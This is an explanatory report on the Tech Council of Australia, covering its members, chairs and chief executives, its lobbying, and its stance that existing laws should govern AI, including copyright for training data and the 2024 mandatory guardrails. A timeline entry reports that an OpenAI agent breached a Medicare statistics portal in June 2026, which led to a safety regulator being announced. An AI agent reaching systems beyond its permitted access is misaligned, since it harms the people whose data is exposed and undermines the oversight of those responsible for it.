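# The Tech Council of Australia: its leaders and its position on AI guardrails

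## What the Tech Council is and who has led it

The Tech Council of Australia (the Council, or TCA) is the national industry body for technology companies in Australia. It launched in August 2021 with 25 members and had more than 170 by February 2026. It lobbies governments on tax, skilled migration, research funding, privacy, cyber security and artificial intelligence. It has held that governments should regulate AI mainly through existing laws. The federal government moved away from that view in September 2024, when it proposed new legal duties for high-risk AI. It moved back towards that view in December 2025, then away again in November 2026, when it announced an AI safety regulator.

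The Council grew out of StartupAUS, a not-for-profit group that promoted technology start-ups. InnovationAus reported at the launch that Alex McCauley, the former chief executive of StartupAUS, had spent about eighteen months bringing founders, investors and multinationals into one body. In a 2023 interview for Griffith's *Atlassian, Canva, Afterpay in tech council push*, the Council's first chief executive, Kate Pounder, said StartupAUS had not been big enough to represent companies like Canva (design software) and Atlassian (workplace software). She said those companies belonged to no advocacy body, and that people in government would rather have one conversation than a hundred.

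### Members and money

The Tech Council of Australia's *About Us* page names the 25 founding members, including Google Australia, Microsoft Australia, Australian companies such as Atlassian, Canva, Afterpay (instalment payments) and HealthEngine (medical bookings), and venture capital firms such as Blackbird. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, joined in 2025, and a Council spokesperson welcomed it in Capital Brief's *OpenAI becomes Tech Council member as it expands in Australia*. IBM and Salesforce, which also sell their own AI, joined in 2023 alongside the phone company Telstra and the pension fund TelstraSuper, according to Technology Decisions' *Tech Council of Australia welcomes new members*. Amazon is on the Council's *Showcase exhibitors* list for 2026, but exhibiting does not prove membership.

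The Council's members include companies that build AI and companies that mainly use it, and AI law could put duties on both. A law might require companies that build models, such as OpenAI and Google, to test them before release, or require companies that use models, such as Telstra and HealthEngine, to tell their customers. Some members would have both kinds of duty because they build AI features on models they buy from other companies. Presumably this gives the Council a reason to want all the duties to be light. Members may also disagree about which of them should carry the duties that remain.

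The Council's constitution requires at least half of the member companies to be Australian. McCauley told InnovationAus that a company could qualify through a "predominant connection" with the country, for instance if its founders started it there. The rule responds to a standing complaint about an older body, the Australian Information Industry Association, which foreign multinationals have long dominated. It limits the number of foreign members but not their size. Members can sit on policy subcommittees and vote on the Council's positions on key issues, according to its *Our Members* page.

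Members of the Tech Council of Australia must pay an annual fee, according to its *Tech Council Membership* page. The Council lobbies the federal government and also receives some money from it, though the sums are small for a body with 170 members. Stoago's *What does Technology Council of Australia Lim do for the Australian Government?* lists seven federal contracts with the Council, worth $570,000 in total, none of which went to open tender. One, for $55,000, pays for a Council membership for the Australian Public Service Commission, the agency responsible for the federal public service workforce.

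### The chairs

Robyn Denholm chaired the Council from its launch until late March 2025. She was already chair of Tesla and an operating partner at Blackbird. At the launch she set three goals: to have a million people in technology jobs by 2025, to make the sector worth $250 billion to the economy by 2030, and to make Australia the best place to start and grow a global company (Technology Decisions, *Industry leaders join forces to launch Tech Council*, 2021). The Council later replaced the first goal with 1.2 million jobs by 2030.

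Her successor, Scott Farquhar, co-founded Atlassian with Mike Cannon-Brookes and had stepped down from the company some months earlier, as InnovationAus reported in *Scott Farquhar takes the chair at Tech Council of Australia*. He also co-founded the investment fund Skip Capital with his wife, Kim Jackson, and had sat on the Council's board since 2021. As chair he has pushed for Australia to become a data centre hub for Southeast Asia, which bears on AI because large models train and run in data centres. In February 2026 he won another three-year term as a director.

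### The chief executives

Kate Pounder, the first chief executive, had spent 15 years on policy work with the federal government and other bodies and had worked at the consultancy McKinsey. She and Andrew Charlton built the consulting firm AlphaBeta and sold it to Accenture. Charlton went into politics and became the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy. Pounder wanted the Council to be "the head, heart and voice of the tech community", and she campaigned mainly on the jobs goal. In mid-2025 she became OpenAI's policy liaison in Australia. She told Capital Brief (*OpenAI's Australian lobbying machine takes shape with Kate Pounder hire*) that a company so important to generative AI should contribute to policy reviews and let Australian decision makers question it directly.

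Sources differ slightly on when she left. Capital Brief says January 2024, and Information Age says "early 2024". But when the Tech Council of Australia (2024) announced her permanent successor on 30 April, it said Ryan Black had been acting chief executive for five months, which suggests she left around the end of 2023. Black, the Council's head of policy, announced no programme of his own in the acting role and afterwards returned to leading its policy and advocacy work.

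Damian Kassabgi took over on 11 June 2024, three months before the government published its proposal for mandatory guardrails, and was in charge when the Council responded to it. He had held senior roles at Afterpay, Uber and Google and had worked in the offices of two prime ministers. In his first announcement, he took up the target of 1.2 million jobs and said he hoped to show people from migrant or poorer backgrounds that they could make a career in technology. He resigned in October 2025, citing work-life balance, and stayed until 5 May 2026, when he was due to become a special adviser to the board.

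Kate Cornick has been chief executive since May 2026, after a decade running LaunchVic, the Victorian government's start-up agency. IT Brief Australia's *Tech Council of Australia appoints new Chief Executive* (2026) reports that she also has a doctorate in optical telecommunications, was a general manager at the national broadband company NBN Co and deputy chief of staff to the federal broadband minister, and took a human resources start-up to a stock exchange listing. On her appointment she promised to help the sector grow, but said nothing specific about AI.

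### How the Council seeks influence

Much of the Council's work is writing submissions to government inquiries. Three subcommittees of members meet monthly, one of them on regulation, and working groups form as needed. The Data/AI group shapes the Council's policy on AI and its regulation. For a submission on cyber security strategy, the Tech Council of Australia (2023) assembled a "tiger team" of experts from member companies. Employees of the companies under discussion therefore help write the Council's advice. This is normal for an industry body and brings in technical knowledge that a small secretariat would lack, but the submissions are best read as the industry's case. Access to this process is also one reason to join. When Collabra, a small Sydney company that builds automation agents for businesses, became a member in October 2025, *Collabra joins Tech Council to help shape responsible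 AI regulation* (Mitchell, 2025) presented membership as a way to take part in making AI rules.

The Council also pays for research. It hired Accenture to measure the sector for the 2021 launch, and Accenture estimated yearly output at $167 billion and the workforce at 861,000. The Council now puts the figures at $248 billion and 949,000. Such numbers have been useful to it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese adopted the target of 1.2 million technology jobs as government policy, probably the Council's clearest success. The Council also takes credit for a $1 billion investment boost for small businesses and for easier rules on employee share schemes, but it is harder to tell how much its lobbying contributed to those.

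Speakers at the Council's first National Tech Summit, held in Brisbane in 2023, included the federal treasurer, Jim Chalmers; the industry minister, Ed Husic; and the opposition's Paul Fletcher. Microsoft, a Council member that sells AI products, ran workshops on generative AI for the participants. Members are also invited to what the Council's membership page calls "political dinners".

Two and a half years after that summit, Fletcher joined the Council's board. Most directors must be the founder, chief executive or chair of a member company (or a partner, in a venture capital firm), but the board also appoints independent directors and has regularly given those seats to former ministers. The first were Wyatt Roy, a former federal innovation minister, and Kate Jones, a former Labor minister in Queensland. Victor Dominello, a former Liberal minister in New South Wales, joined in 2023. In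 December 2025, Fletcher, a minister in the Liberal-led Morrison government, and Jaala Pulford, a former innovation minister in Victoria's Labor government, replaced Jones and Dominello. In *Robyn Denholm to leave Tech Council amid major board shake-up*, Mathers quoted a statement in which Farquhar spoke of a "bipartisan approach". This approach is useful because, whichever major party governs, someone on the board has served in government with its people.

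Company leaders fill most of the other seats. By March 2026, according to Offshore Watch's *Tech Council of Australia*, they included Cliff Obrecht of Canva, Anthony Eisen of Afterpay and its parent company Block, Didier Elzinga of the staff-survey company Culture Amp, Michelle Simmons of Silicon Quantum Computing, Eglantine Etiemble of the power company EnergyAustralia, and Katherine McConnell of the household-energy company Brighte, who took Denholm's place. The large foreign AI developers pay fees and can vote, but the directors come mostly from Australian companies, and no one on that list works for Google, Microsoft or OpenAI.

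Some of the Council's leaders have also served on government reviews. Denholm led the Strategic Examination of Research and Development, a federal review of the national research system, while she sat on the Council's board. According to InnovationAus, her staying on the board gave the Council "key input" into the review. The Council had a direct interest in the outcome, because it campaigns for a more generous research tax incentive and wants investment in technology research and adoption to reach 4.6 per cent of GDP by 2035. Cornick was also on the review's panel, but the government chose her in 2024, when she still worked for LaunchVic, so her seat should not be counted as one the Council won.

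The biggest AI companies can reach ministers and officials without the Council. OpenAI executives met Chalmers in 2025 to discuss possible investments. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources consulted Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, while drafting its expectations for data centres, according to an internal department briefing (2026). The Council's position on AI is thus what a broad group of companies could agree on, and any of them may ask for something different in private.

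### Terms used in the debate

In Australian AI policy, a guardrail is a duty meant to keep AI from doing harm. The mandatory guardrails are ten legal duties that the government proposed in September 2024 in a consultation document known as the Proposals Paper. They would apply to high-risk AI, meaning AI whose use could seriously harm people's rights, safety or interests. The dispute was partly about which AI should count as high-risk. General-purpose AI is a model that people can put to many uses, including ones its developer did not plan, so it doesn't fit easily into a law that classifies AI by use.

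A developer is an organisation that builds an AI system, and a deployer is one that uses it. If a hospital buys a program that reads X-rays, the software company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. A technology-neutral law applies regardless of the tool used. For example, an employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks anti-discrimination law whether a manager or a computer program screened them. An AI Act, by contrast, is a single law covering AI across the whole economy, like the European Union's. Frontier AI, a term that entered Australian policy later, means the most advanced models at a given time.

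### Federal AI policy from 2023 to 2026

- June 2023: the government publishes a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI.
- January 2024: in its interim response, it says it will consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings.
- September 2024: it proposes the ten mandatory guardrails in the Proposals Paper.
- 25 November 2025: ministers announce an AI Safety Institute to assess risks and advise on them, in the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, with $29.9 million over four years, according to Australia's ABC News (2026).
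- December 2025: the government releases the National AI Plan, which relies on existing laws in place of the mandatory guardrails.
- 23 March 2026: it issues its expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers.
- 15 July 2026: Albanese sets up an Office of AI and promises legislated standards by early 2027, in the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests*, a change of course that Information Age, in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, called significant.
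- 10 November 2026: Albanese announces a safety regulator for frontier AI companies, following an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare statistics portal in June, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

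## The argument that existing laws should govern AI

Kate Pounder welcomed the federal discussion paper on the day the government released it in June 2023. In a statement published by the Tech Council of Australia, she said it was a "common misconception" that AI in Australia was unregulated. The country had no AI-specific law, but its laws on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection, intellectual property and workplace safety already applied to AI. She also said it was time to discuss whether Australia needed stronger governance, and praised the industry minister, Ed Husic, for planning to assess existing laws before looking for gaps.

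The Council turned this into a full argument twice that year, in its response to the discussion paper and in an October submission to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry. The two documents share whole sentences. In both, the Council supported some regulation. It told the federal government that new "guardrails and regulations" were necessary, according to InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*, and it backed "regulatory safeguards" in the October document, the Tech Council of Australia's *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023). Its argument runs roughly as follows:

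1. AI is many technologies with many uses, so one set of rules will not suit them all.
2. Technology-neutral laws, and laws for particular industries, already cover most of the harms.
3. Governments and regulators should find out where those laws fall short before they write new ones.
4. They should then fill the gaps in existing law, without an AI Act or broad bans.

### Many technologies, many uses

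The Council compared AI to manufacturing, which Australia regulates without a Manufacturing Act. The Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates medical products, food authorities enforce food standards, and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) oversees product safety. The Council argued that AI is just as varied, because a company that uses it for internal paperwork runs very different risks from a police force or a surgeon. Pounder made the same point in Digital Nation's *What AI regulation might look like in Australia*. She wanted regulators to be methodical, and said she was seeking rules that worked, not trying to delay them.

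But a single law can treat different uses differently. In its *Submission to the DISR*, the consumer group CHOICE asked for an economy-wide AI law that would sort uses by risk and restrict or prohibit the high-risk ones. The European Union's AI Act also sorts uses by risk, and the Council cited it as an example of a risk-based approach in a footnote to its New South Wales submission. The manufacturing comparison has a similar weakness. The ACCC's product safety work covers kettles, cots and much else under one consumer law, so manufacturers face general rules as well as specialised ones, and an AI Act could provide the general rules for AI.

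Different uses of AI can also cause the same legal problem. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out that systems which keep learning may act in ways nobody intended. This may expose gaps in technology-neutral laws and could cause problems under several laws at once. The Council answered that adding AI-specific rules to technology-neutral ones would create "complexity and confusion". That is a fair concern for companies that already have a specialist regulator, though Parliament could exempt them from the overlapping duties.

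### What existing laws cover

The Council added competition law and company directors' duties to the laws on Pounder's list. It also included international technical standards and the practices of leading companies, such as testing a system before release or hiring outside auditors.

Discrimination law already forbids a bank from using software that refuses loans to women more often than to men with the same finances. But a woman who applies sees only her own refusal. To complain, she must first suspect the software and then get evidence of how it treated other people, and by then she has lost the loan.

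Consumer and digital rights groups have raised both parts of this problem, proof and timing. Digital Rights Watch observes in its *Submission* (2024) that people know when a toaster doesn't toast but can hardly judge whether an AI product works properly, so they cannot use consumer law to get a remedy. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, argued that authorities enforce existing laws mainly after the event, while AI can do harm quickly and sometimes without anyone noticing. Pane was criticising the National AI Plan (*Australia's AI plan criticised for business focus over safety & rights*, IT Brief Australia, 2025), but his point applies equally to the Council's argument. He wanted mandatory risk assessments for AI in fields such as healthcare, law enforcement and finance. Rafi Alam of CHOICE wanted companies to guarantee that their systems are safe before releasing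 them (Alam, in *This is what Australia needs to do to regulate AI*).

The timing objection is much weaker in medicine, where companies generally need approval before they sell a device, than in hiring or lending, where nobody has to approve the software first.

The Council partly answered this objection in its submission. It described risk assessments before release, outside audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), but as voluntary practices at leading companies. It also conceded part of the problem of proof. It listed "important gaps" that included uncertainty about who is responsible along the chain from developer to deployer, and the lack of settled ways to make AI systems explainable. It said regulators had not made clear how existing laws apply to AI or how they would enforce them.

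The Consumer Policy Research Centre's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023) finds "major weaknesses" in Australian consumer protection and calls consumer and privacy law very weak by the standards of the EU, the US and Asia. If that is right, governing AI with existing law means relying on weak protections. The Council agreed about privacy. Pounder said in Digital Nation's *What gaps need to be addressed for AI regulation* that Australia had not properly updated its Privacy Act in years and that reform would be key. There may be less agreement about consumer law. Digital Rights Watch supports a general ban on unfair trading, while *Unfair Trading Practices* (2024), a paper on the Council's member portal, argues that consumer law already prohibits such practices and that a new ban would intervene extensively in how businesses operate. The paper may not state the Council's official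 position.

### Finding the gaps first

A government that legislates before it knows what existing laws do may duplicate or contradict them. The Council also warned that premature rules can hurt start-ups more than other companies. These are good reasons to review existing laws first, but a review takes time, and people go without protection in the meantime.

Consumer law shows how long this can take. The Australian Treasury (2025) reviewed whether it was still fit for purpose as AI spread. It opened consultation on 15 October 2024, sixteen months after the federal discussion paper, gave people four weeks to respond, and reported in October 2025. The review covered only one area of law, and Parliament would still have to pass any amendment. Privacy law has taken longer. Pane called the "light touch" privacy rules that Australia applied to businesses in 2000 an "abject failure", and Pounder's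 complaint about the outdated Privacy Act suggests that a known gap can stay open for years. In early 2024, when the government planned to leave low- and medium-risk AI to existing law, CHOICE was already complaining of "serious gaps" (CHOICE's *Australians want AI regulation, but the government is falling short*).

The Council did propose that in the meantime governments give regulators expert help to interpret and enforce existing laws, which would not need new legislation. But its New South Wales submission set no deadline for finding or closing the gaps, and answering the critics' objection would require one.

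### Filling gaps without an AI Act

The Council wanted "targeted review and reform" where there were genuine gaps. It opposed "wide-scale blanket bans or moratoria", which leaves room for narrow bans. It asked regulators to concentrate on higher-risk uses, such as facial recognition and public-facing government services. In New South Wales it added critical infrastructure, defence and national security to that list.

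The Council warned that AI-specific rules, combined with tighter copyright law, could drive investment and expertise away. Its New South Wales submission does not estimate how much. The submission does include a forecast that generative AI could add $45 billion to $115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030. The forecast comes from research by the Council and Microsoft, which sells generative AI, and it does not estimate how much of that money an AI Act would cost.

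The Law Council of Australia's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* agrees with the Tech Council in opposing a comprehensive AI Act. But the Law Council still wanted a "precautionary approach" where existing laws fall short, with broader versions of current laws and, where necessary, new targeted ones. A Senate committee disagreed with both bodies. Australian Parliament's *Final report* (2024) recommends a dedicated law for high-risk uses across the whole economy.

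Pane objected that relying on many laws fragments regulation, because the government has to update each law and nobody designed them to work together. In the bank example, the difficulty of seeing inside a system can defeat a complaint under discrimination, consumer or privacy law, and Parliament would have to fix this in each law. The Council acknowledged a similar problem when it said Australia had no way of coordinating AI policy and risked inconsistent requirements. It proposed better coordination among regulators, which would help them interpret the laws consistently but could not add missing duties to those laws.

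### Copyright and training data

Existing copyright law already restricts AI, and the Council wants to change it. Developers train models on copies of enormous numbers of books, songs, images and web pages. In Australia, anyone who copies a protected work generally needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. Australia's exceptions are narrower than fair use, a broad exception that United States courts apply case by case. A proposed text and data mining exception would let developers copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission.

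In 2023 the Council asked only for detailed consultation on whether copyright reform was needed, but it fairly clearly favoured reform. It told the federal government that Australia's copyright regime was "amongst the most stringent in the world" and unclear about generative AI. It said this could stop companies training models locally and keep Australian culture and language out of the models. Pounder told Digital Nation that copyright law rests on scarcity and the need to reward production, and that limits on training data could make AI less fair and less representative. Google, a Council member, had already argued for a copyright exception.

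Scott Farquhar was more direct at the National Press Club in July 2025, where he spoke as the Council's chair. He called for looser rules so that AI models could train on creative works without payment, according to InDaily Queensland (2025). In August he told the ABC's *7.30* programme that AI mining of data was "probably illegal under Australian law" and that this hurt investment, as The Guardian reported. He wanted American-style fair use. He also said he wouldn't mind others using Atlassian's intellectual property without paying if it led to better software (Startup Daily, 2025). Atlassian, which Startup Daily valued at $60 billion, can afford that more easily than a songwriter who lives on royalties. *Scott Farquhar's AI copyright dilemma* (2025) praises much of the Press Club address but calls the copyright proposal one of its more contentious parts.

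In October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the text and data mining exception he had asked for. In December the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, found no current case for changing copyright law, according to the record companies' association, ARIA (2025). The commission recommended a three-year review before the government considered any exemption for AI, McGuire (2025) reported. In April 2026 the government repeated that it was not considering the exception, according to Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026).

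Anthropic and other AI companies then offered billions of dollars of data centre investment in return for a copyright carve-out, and the governing Labor Party was split, according to *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two days after that report, Albanese said no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, including control of the price, and called anything less "theft" (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026).

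By September, however, a leak had revealed that Labor was considering ways to allow training on local content, as Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported. In a letter to Albanese, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rightsholders described two of the reported options. One would protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of licensing deals. The other was a form of collective licensing, in which one body licenses many owners' works together. The signatories objected that developers could then take work unless its owner opted out. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) added statutory licensing to the list in early November and noted that the government had published no draft law.

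On 24 November a parliamentary committee backed finding a new way to compensate artists. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that the opposition Coalition supported a change and the music industry opposed one. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters, nevertheless welcomes the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. The committee's report did not itself change the law. All the options in the two letters would pay at least some rightsholders, so they fall short of the free use that Farquhar asked for.

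Rightsholders disagree with Farquhar about what is holding up investment. Dean Ormston, the chief executive of APRA AMCOS, responded to Farquhar's comments at a conference by saying the industry had every chance to negotiate with creators but chose not to. In September 2026 APRA AMCOS told the parliamentary committee that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. This is slightly at odds with ARIA's report that the Productivity Commission saw licensing markets developing, though both could be true if the deals so far involve smaller companies or other kinds of material.

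The Council's copyright position is only partly consistent with its general argument. The Council recommends updating old laws, and in 2023 it listed copyright as an area where Australian law was out of date. Fair use is also technology-neutral, since it covers any kind of copying. But the Council also argued that existing technology-neutral laws had worked well for decades, and Farquhar complained that one of those laws did apply to AI. His proposal also fits badly with the principle of finding the gaps first. The Productivity Commission took the careful look at copyright that the Council had asked for and, according to ARIA, found no reason to change the law yet. Elsewhere in the Council's argument, a gap is a harm that the law fails to prevent, but in this case it is something that companies want to do and the law probably forbids.

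### The New South Wales Digital Work Systems Bill

The NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025) works entirely by amending the state's Work Health and Safety Act 2011, which the Council had named as one of the laws already governing AI. The bill defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform" (Rose (2026), in *New South Wales government passes nation-first work health and safety obligations*). Businesses must make sure that such systems do not cause unsafe workloads, unreasonable performance tracking, excessive surveillance or discriminatory allocation of work. For example, a warehouse operator whose software sets the pace for its staff would have to check that the pace was safe. Union officials who suspect a breach can inspect the system.

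The Council said in November 2025 that the bill raised "serious issues for tech innovators and developers". *NSW AI Laws* (Marin-Guzman, 2025) reported that it objected to the bill's broad scope and to the unions' powers to examine AI, algorithms and online platforms. HR Leader lists the Council among the bill's opponents, with the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Industry Group. Those two joined a statement by ten industry bodies (Dynamic Business) that closely resembles the Council's 2023 argument. The ten bodies said that safety law already imposed technology-neutral duties covering workloads, rosters and surveillance, and that the bill "does not fix a gap in the law" (*Industry hits back at NSW's digital access bill for unions*, techpartner.news).

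The NSW Government said the bill clarified and added to existing safety duties. The shop and warehouse workers' union, the SDA, said it modernised them. Both houses passed it with amendments on 12 February 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *NSW becomes first Australian state to regulate digital safety risks*. The Business Council of Australia's *NSW Government gives unions new digital power to access every workplace* acknowledges that the amendments added "important guardrails" but calls the law "deeply flawed". The Australian Industry Group complained that the law's AI-specific duties put New South Wales out of step with every other state and territory.

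The bill took the form the Council had recommended, adding duties to an existing law instead of creating an AI Act, but the Council still opposed it. Its complaint about scope is consistent with its principles, because it wanted duties to match the risk and the word "automation" could cover very ordinary software. It had also asked New South Wales to coordinate with the rest of the country. Its opposition is harder to reconcile with its own 2023 submission, in which it told the same state's parliament that businesses lacked clarity about how existing laws applied to AI. A law that spells out what safety duties mean for algorithms partly addresses that problem.

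The dispute over union inspections is partly an old one between employers and unions, and the Council's four premises do not settle who should be allowed to inspect a workplace. But someone has to be able to inspect these systems, or workers will have the same trouble proving a breach as the woman the bank turned down. A narrower bill that let only the state's safety regulator inspect them would have better tested whether the Council accepts new AI duties in existing law.

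## The mandatory guardrails proposal and the Council's response

By early 2024 the government had partly agreed with the critics, concluding that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm from AI before it happened. On 5 September 2024 it released the Proposals Paper and asked the public whether the ten guardrails were the right duties, which AI they should cover and how Parliament should make them law.

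On the same day, the government released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses adopt AI, developed it for any organisation that uses AI, whatever the risk. Nine of its ten guardrails match the mandatory ones almost word for word. The tenth is to consult the people an organisation's systems affect, while the tenth mandatory guardrail would require organisations to prove their compliance through a formal assessment. The government wanted businesses to use the standard to prepare for the law. It did not think voluntary rules were enough in high-risk settings, and reported that most respondents to its 2023 discussion paper agreed.

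### The ten guardrails, applied to a CV-screening tool

If an employer buys a program that scores job applicants' CVs and rejects the lowest scorers, the software company is the developer and the employer is the deployer. The government gave automated CV screening as an example of high-risk AI, because it can keep people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. Amazon had already abandoned a hiring program that favoured men.

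Discrimination law already applies to this employer, and privacy law may limit what it does with the information in the CVs. But the government observed that many existing laws put duties on the organisation using AI rather than the one that built it, and that Australia had few rules for AI development. The employer may therefore be liable for a bias that only the software company could have found.

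The guardrails would give both companies new duties. The table applies the government's general division to this example.

| Guardrail | Software company | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publishes who is responsible for compliance and how it trains staff | Publishes who oversees the tool in use |
| 2. Risk management | Looks for foreseeable harms, such as bias against women | Manages the risks in its own hiring and follows the instructions |
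| 3. Data | Checks and records the data behind the tool | Checks any data it adds |
| 4. Testing | Tests the tool before release and keeps improving it | Watches for new problems |
| 5. Human oversight | Designs the tool so that people can understand and overrule it | Trains recruiters to judge its scores |
| 6. Disclosure | Makes it possible to label AI-generated content, which matters little here | Tells applicants that AI helped decide |
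| 7. Complaints | No duty | Gives applicants a way to challenge the result |
| 8. Sharing information | Explains the tool's limits and risks to the employer | Reports failures to the software company |
| 9. Records | Keeps records of design, data and testing | Keeps records of use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Shows before release that it has complied | May need a new assessment if it retrains the tool |

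A rejected applicant would learn that AI had played a part in the decision, and the employer would have to tell her enough to challenge it meaningfully. She still might not see how the tool scored other applicants, but regulators and assessors would receive the records and could compare the scores for her. If a regulator did so, that would solve much of the problem of proof.

The proposal left open whether software companies could carry out their own conformity assessments, even though they would have an obvious incentive to pass themselves. The government was also unsure when a deployer should be treated as a developer. If the employer retrained the tool on its own past hiring decisions, it might introduce a bias that the software company had never seen. In the European Union, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's role, and the Australian government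 asked whether it should adopt a similar rule.

None of this would replace existing law. The federal privacy regulator, the OAIC, supported that point in its *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. The employer would still have to obey discrimination law even if the tool had passed every assessment.

### Deciding what is high-risk

The government proposed principles for organisations to apply to each use of AI. They would consider possible harm to:

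- a person's human rights;
- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- a person's legal position, reputation or similarly important interests;
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

They would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm could be. The guardrails would probably not cover software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets, but they might cover rostering software if it ignored employees' caring duties. The government planned to treat defence and national security separately.

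The EU and Canada had instead drawn up lists of high-risk uses. With a list, companies can more easily tell whether a use counts as high-risk, but the list can miss new uses and include harmless ones. Principles can cover new uses, but companies may interpret them in their own favour. Under the government's principles, one factor in judging severity is how well an organisation has already reduced the risk, so a company could argue that its precautions make a system low-risk and that it therefore has no legal duty to take them.

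The government proposed applying guardrails to all general-purpose models, but also asked whether to limit them to some. One possible threshold was the computing used in training, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Canada's draft law covered every general-purpose model, while the EU put basic duties on all of them and further duties on those that posed "systemic risk". Australian developers of such models would have to test them for dangerous capabilities by trying to make them misbehave. Anyone training a large, advanced model that might develop such capabilities would also have to tell the government.

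If the employer screened CVs with a general-purpose chatbot instead of a specialised tool, the chatbot's developer would have to deal with the risks of all foreseeable uses by its customers. The employer would assess the risks of using the chatbot for hiring.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

Parliament could add the guardrails to existing laws one at a time, which the government called a domain-specific approach. Businesses already know these laws, and a company working in one industry would face little duplication. But different departments might define high-risk AI differently, and Parliament could add pre-sale duties only to existing regimes that allow them, such as medical device law.

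Framework legislation would provide a single set of definitions and guardrails for other laws to adopt. It would have no effect until Parliament amended those laws to refer to it. Regulators would then enforce the guardrails with their existing powers, so some developers might still escape them.

An AI Act would apply the guardrails directly to developers and deployers across the economy. An independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with more powers, would enforce them. The government acknowledged that an Act might duplicate existing duties, and suggested exempting industries whose laws already gave equal protection. It did not choose between the options, but the AI Act was the only one it described as giving full coverage.

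### The Council's response

The Council's first response under Damian Kassabgi was warmer than its 2023 submissions might suggest. Its *TCA Summary*, written for members on 5 or 6 September, mostly describes the government's documents but briefly gives the Council's own view. The Council called the two releases "crucial steps" and liked the risk-based approach. It said it supported the release of "the proposals paper for mandatory safeguards", which does not necessarily mean it supported all ten guardrails.

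The Council planned to consult its Data and AI working group on 10 September and lodge a submission by 4 October. A search did not find the submission, though it may be public. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* page records more than 300 submissions, most from people and organisations that agreed to publication.

The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, a chapter of the Senate committee's final report, nevertheless records one of the Council's positions in the consultation. The Council was among those that wanted to define high-risk AI by principles plus a non-exhaustive list of examples. In September it had asked where the thresholds would lie and whether organisations would assess themselves. A list of examples would answer part of that. An employer using a CV-screening tool could find it on the list, but a company with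 a new kind of product would still have to interpret the principles.

The Council had also given evidence to the Senate committee before the Proposals Paper existed, so that evidence cannot be a response to the guardrails. It lodged a written submission, appeared at a hearing on 21 May 2024 and sent written answers that the committee received on 19 June, according to Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*. In those answers, the Council called transparency a key principle of international governance and responsible AI adoption, and defined it as being able to see the data, algorithms and calculations that produce a system's behaviour. Several of the guardrails would turn that principle into legal duties, but the Council could support the principle without wanting all of those duties.

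The Council said less about the other disputed points in its September summary. It did not mention the government's plans for general-purpose models, although members such as Google and Microsoft build them. It asked how the guardrails would apply to organisations and how regulators would enforce them against those using AI, but it did not propose how to divide duties between developers and deployers. On alignment with other countries, it noted that the voluntary standard drew on international standards, and in its answers to the Senate it had described Singapore's draft framework for generative AI. It did not ask Australia to copy a particular country's law in either document.

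The Council was clearer about the legislative options, supporting those that would use the expertise of "well-established regulators" and coordinate them well. This suggests it preferred the domain-specific approach or framework legislation, though an AI Act enforced by an existing regulator might also have satisfied it.

For the CV-screening tool, this preference would matter more than the definition of high-risk. Parliament could fairly easily require the employer to tell applicants about the tool and handle their complaints, since employers already have duties under discrimination and workplace law. It would be harder to make the software company test the tool before selling it, because those laws don't provide for approving products before sale. The Council's preferred approach could therefore leave most of the new duties with the employer, unless Parliament also gave existing regulators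 new powers over developers.

### Critics on both sides

In its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the think tank Per Capita called for a new AI Act, an AI Commissioner with authority across the whole economy, and a government list of high-risk settings. The Council also wanted a list, alongside principles, so the two disagreed much less about how to define high-risk AI than about who should regulate it.

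In its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, ACCAN, which represents phone and internet customers, supports mandatory duties that would apply across the economy before harm occurs, as a default baseline for both government and business. For the CV-screening tool, this baseline would close the gap that the Council's route might leave, because the software company would have duties even if no existing regulator could reach it. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) also supports an AI Act.

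Other bodies were more cautious than the Council. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, wanted the government to set policy objectives for each sector before it imposed any guardrails (Omaar (2024), in *Comments to Australia’s Department of Industry, Science and Resources*). This would help show how a guardrail's purpose in hiring, for example, differed from its purpose in medicine. It would also delay protection in every sector, including those where the harm is already well known. The Digital Industry Group, which represents online platforms, told the Senate committee that the government should consider clarifying and strengthening existing frameworks before enacting AI-specific laws.

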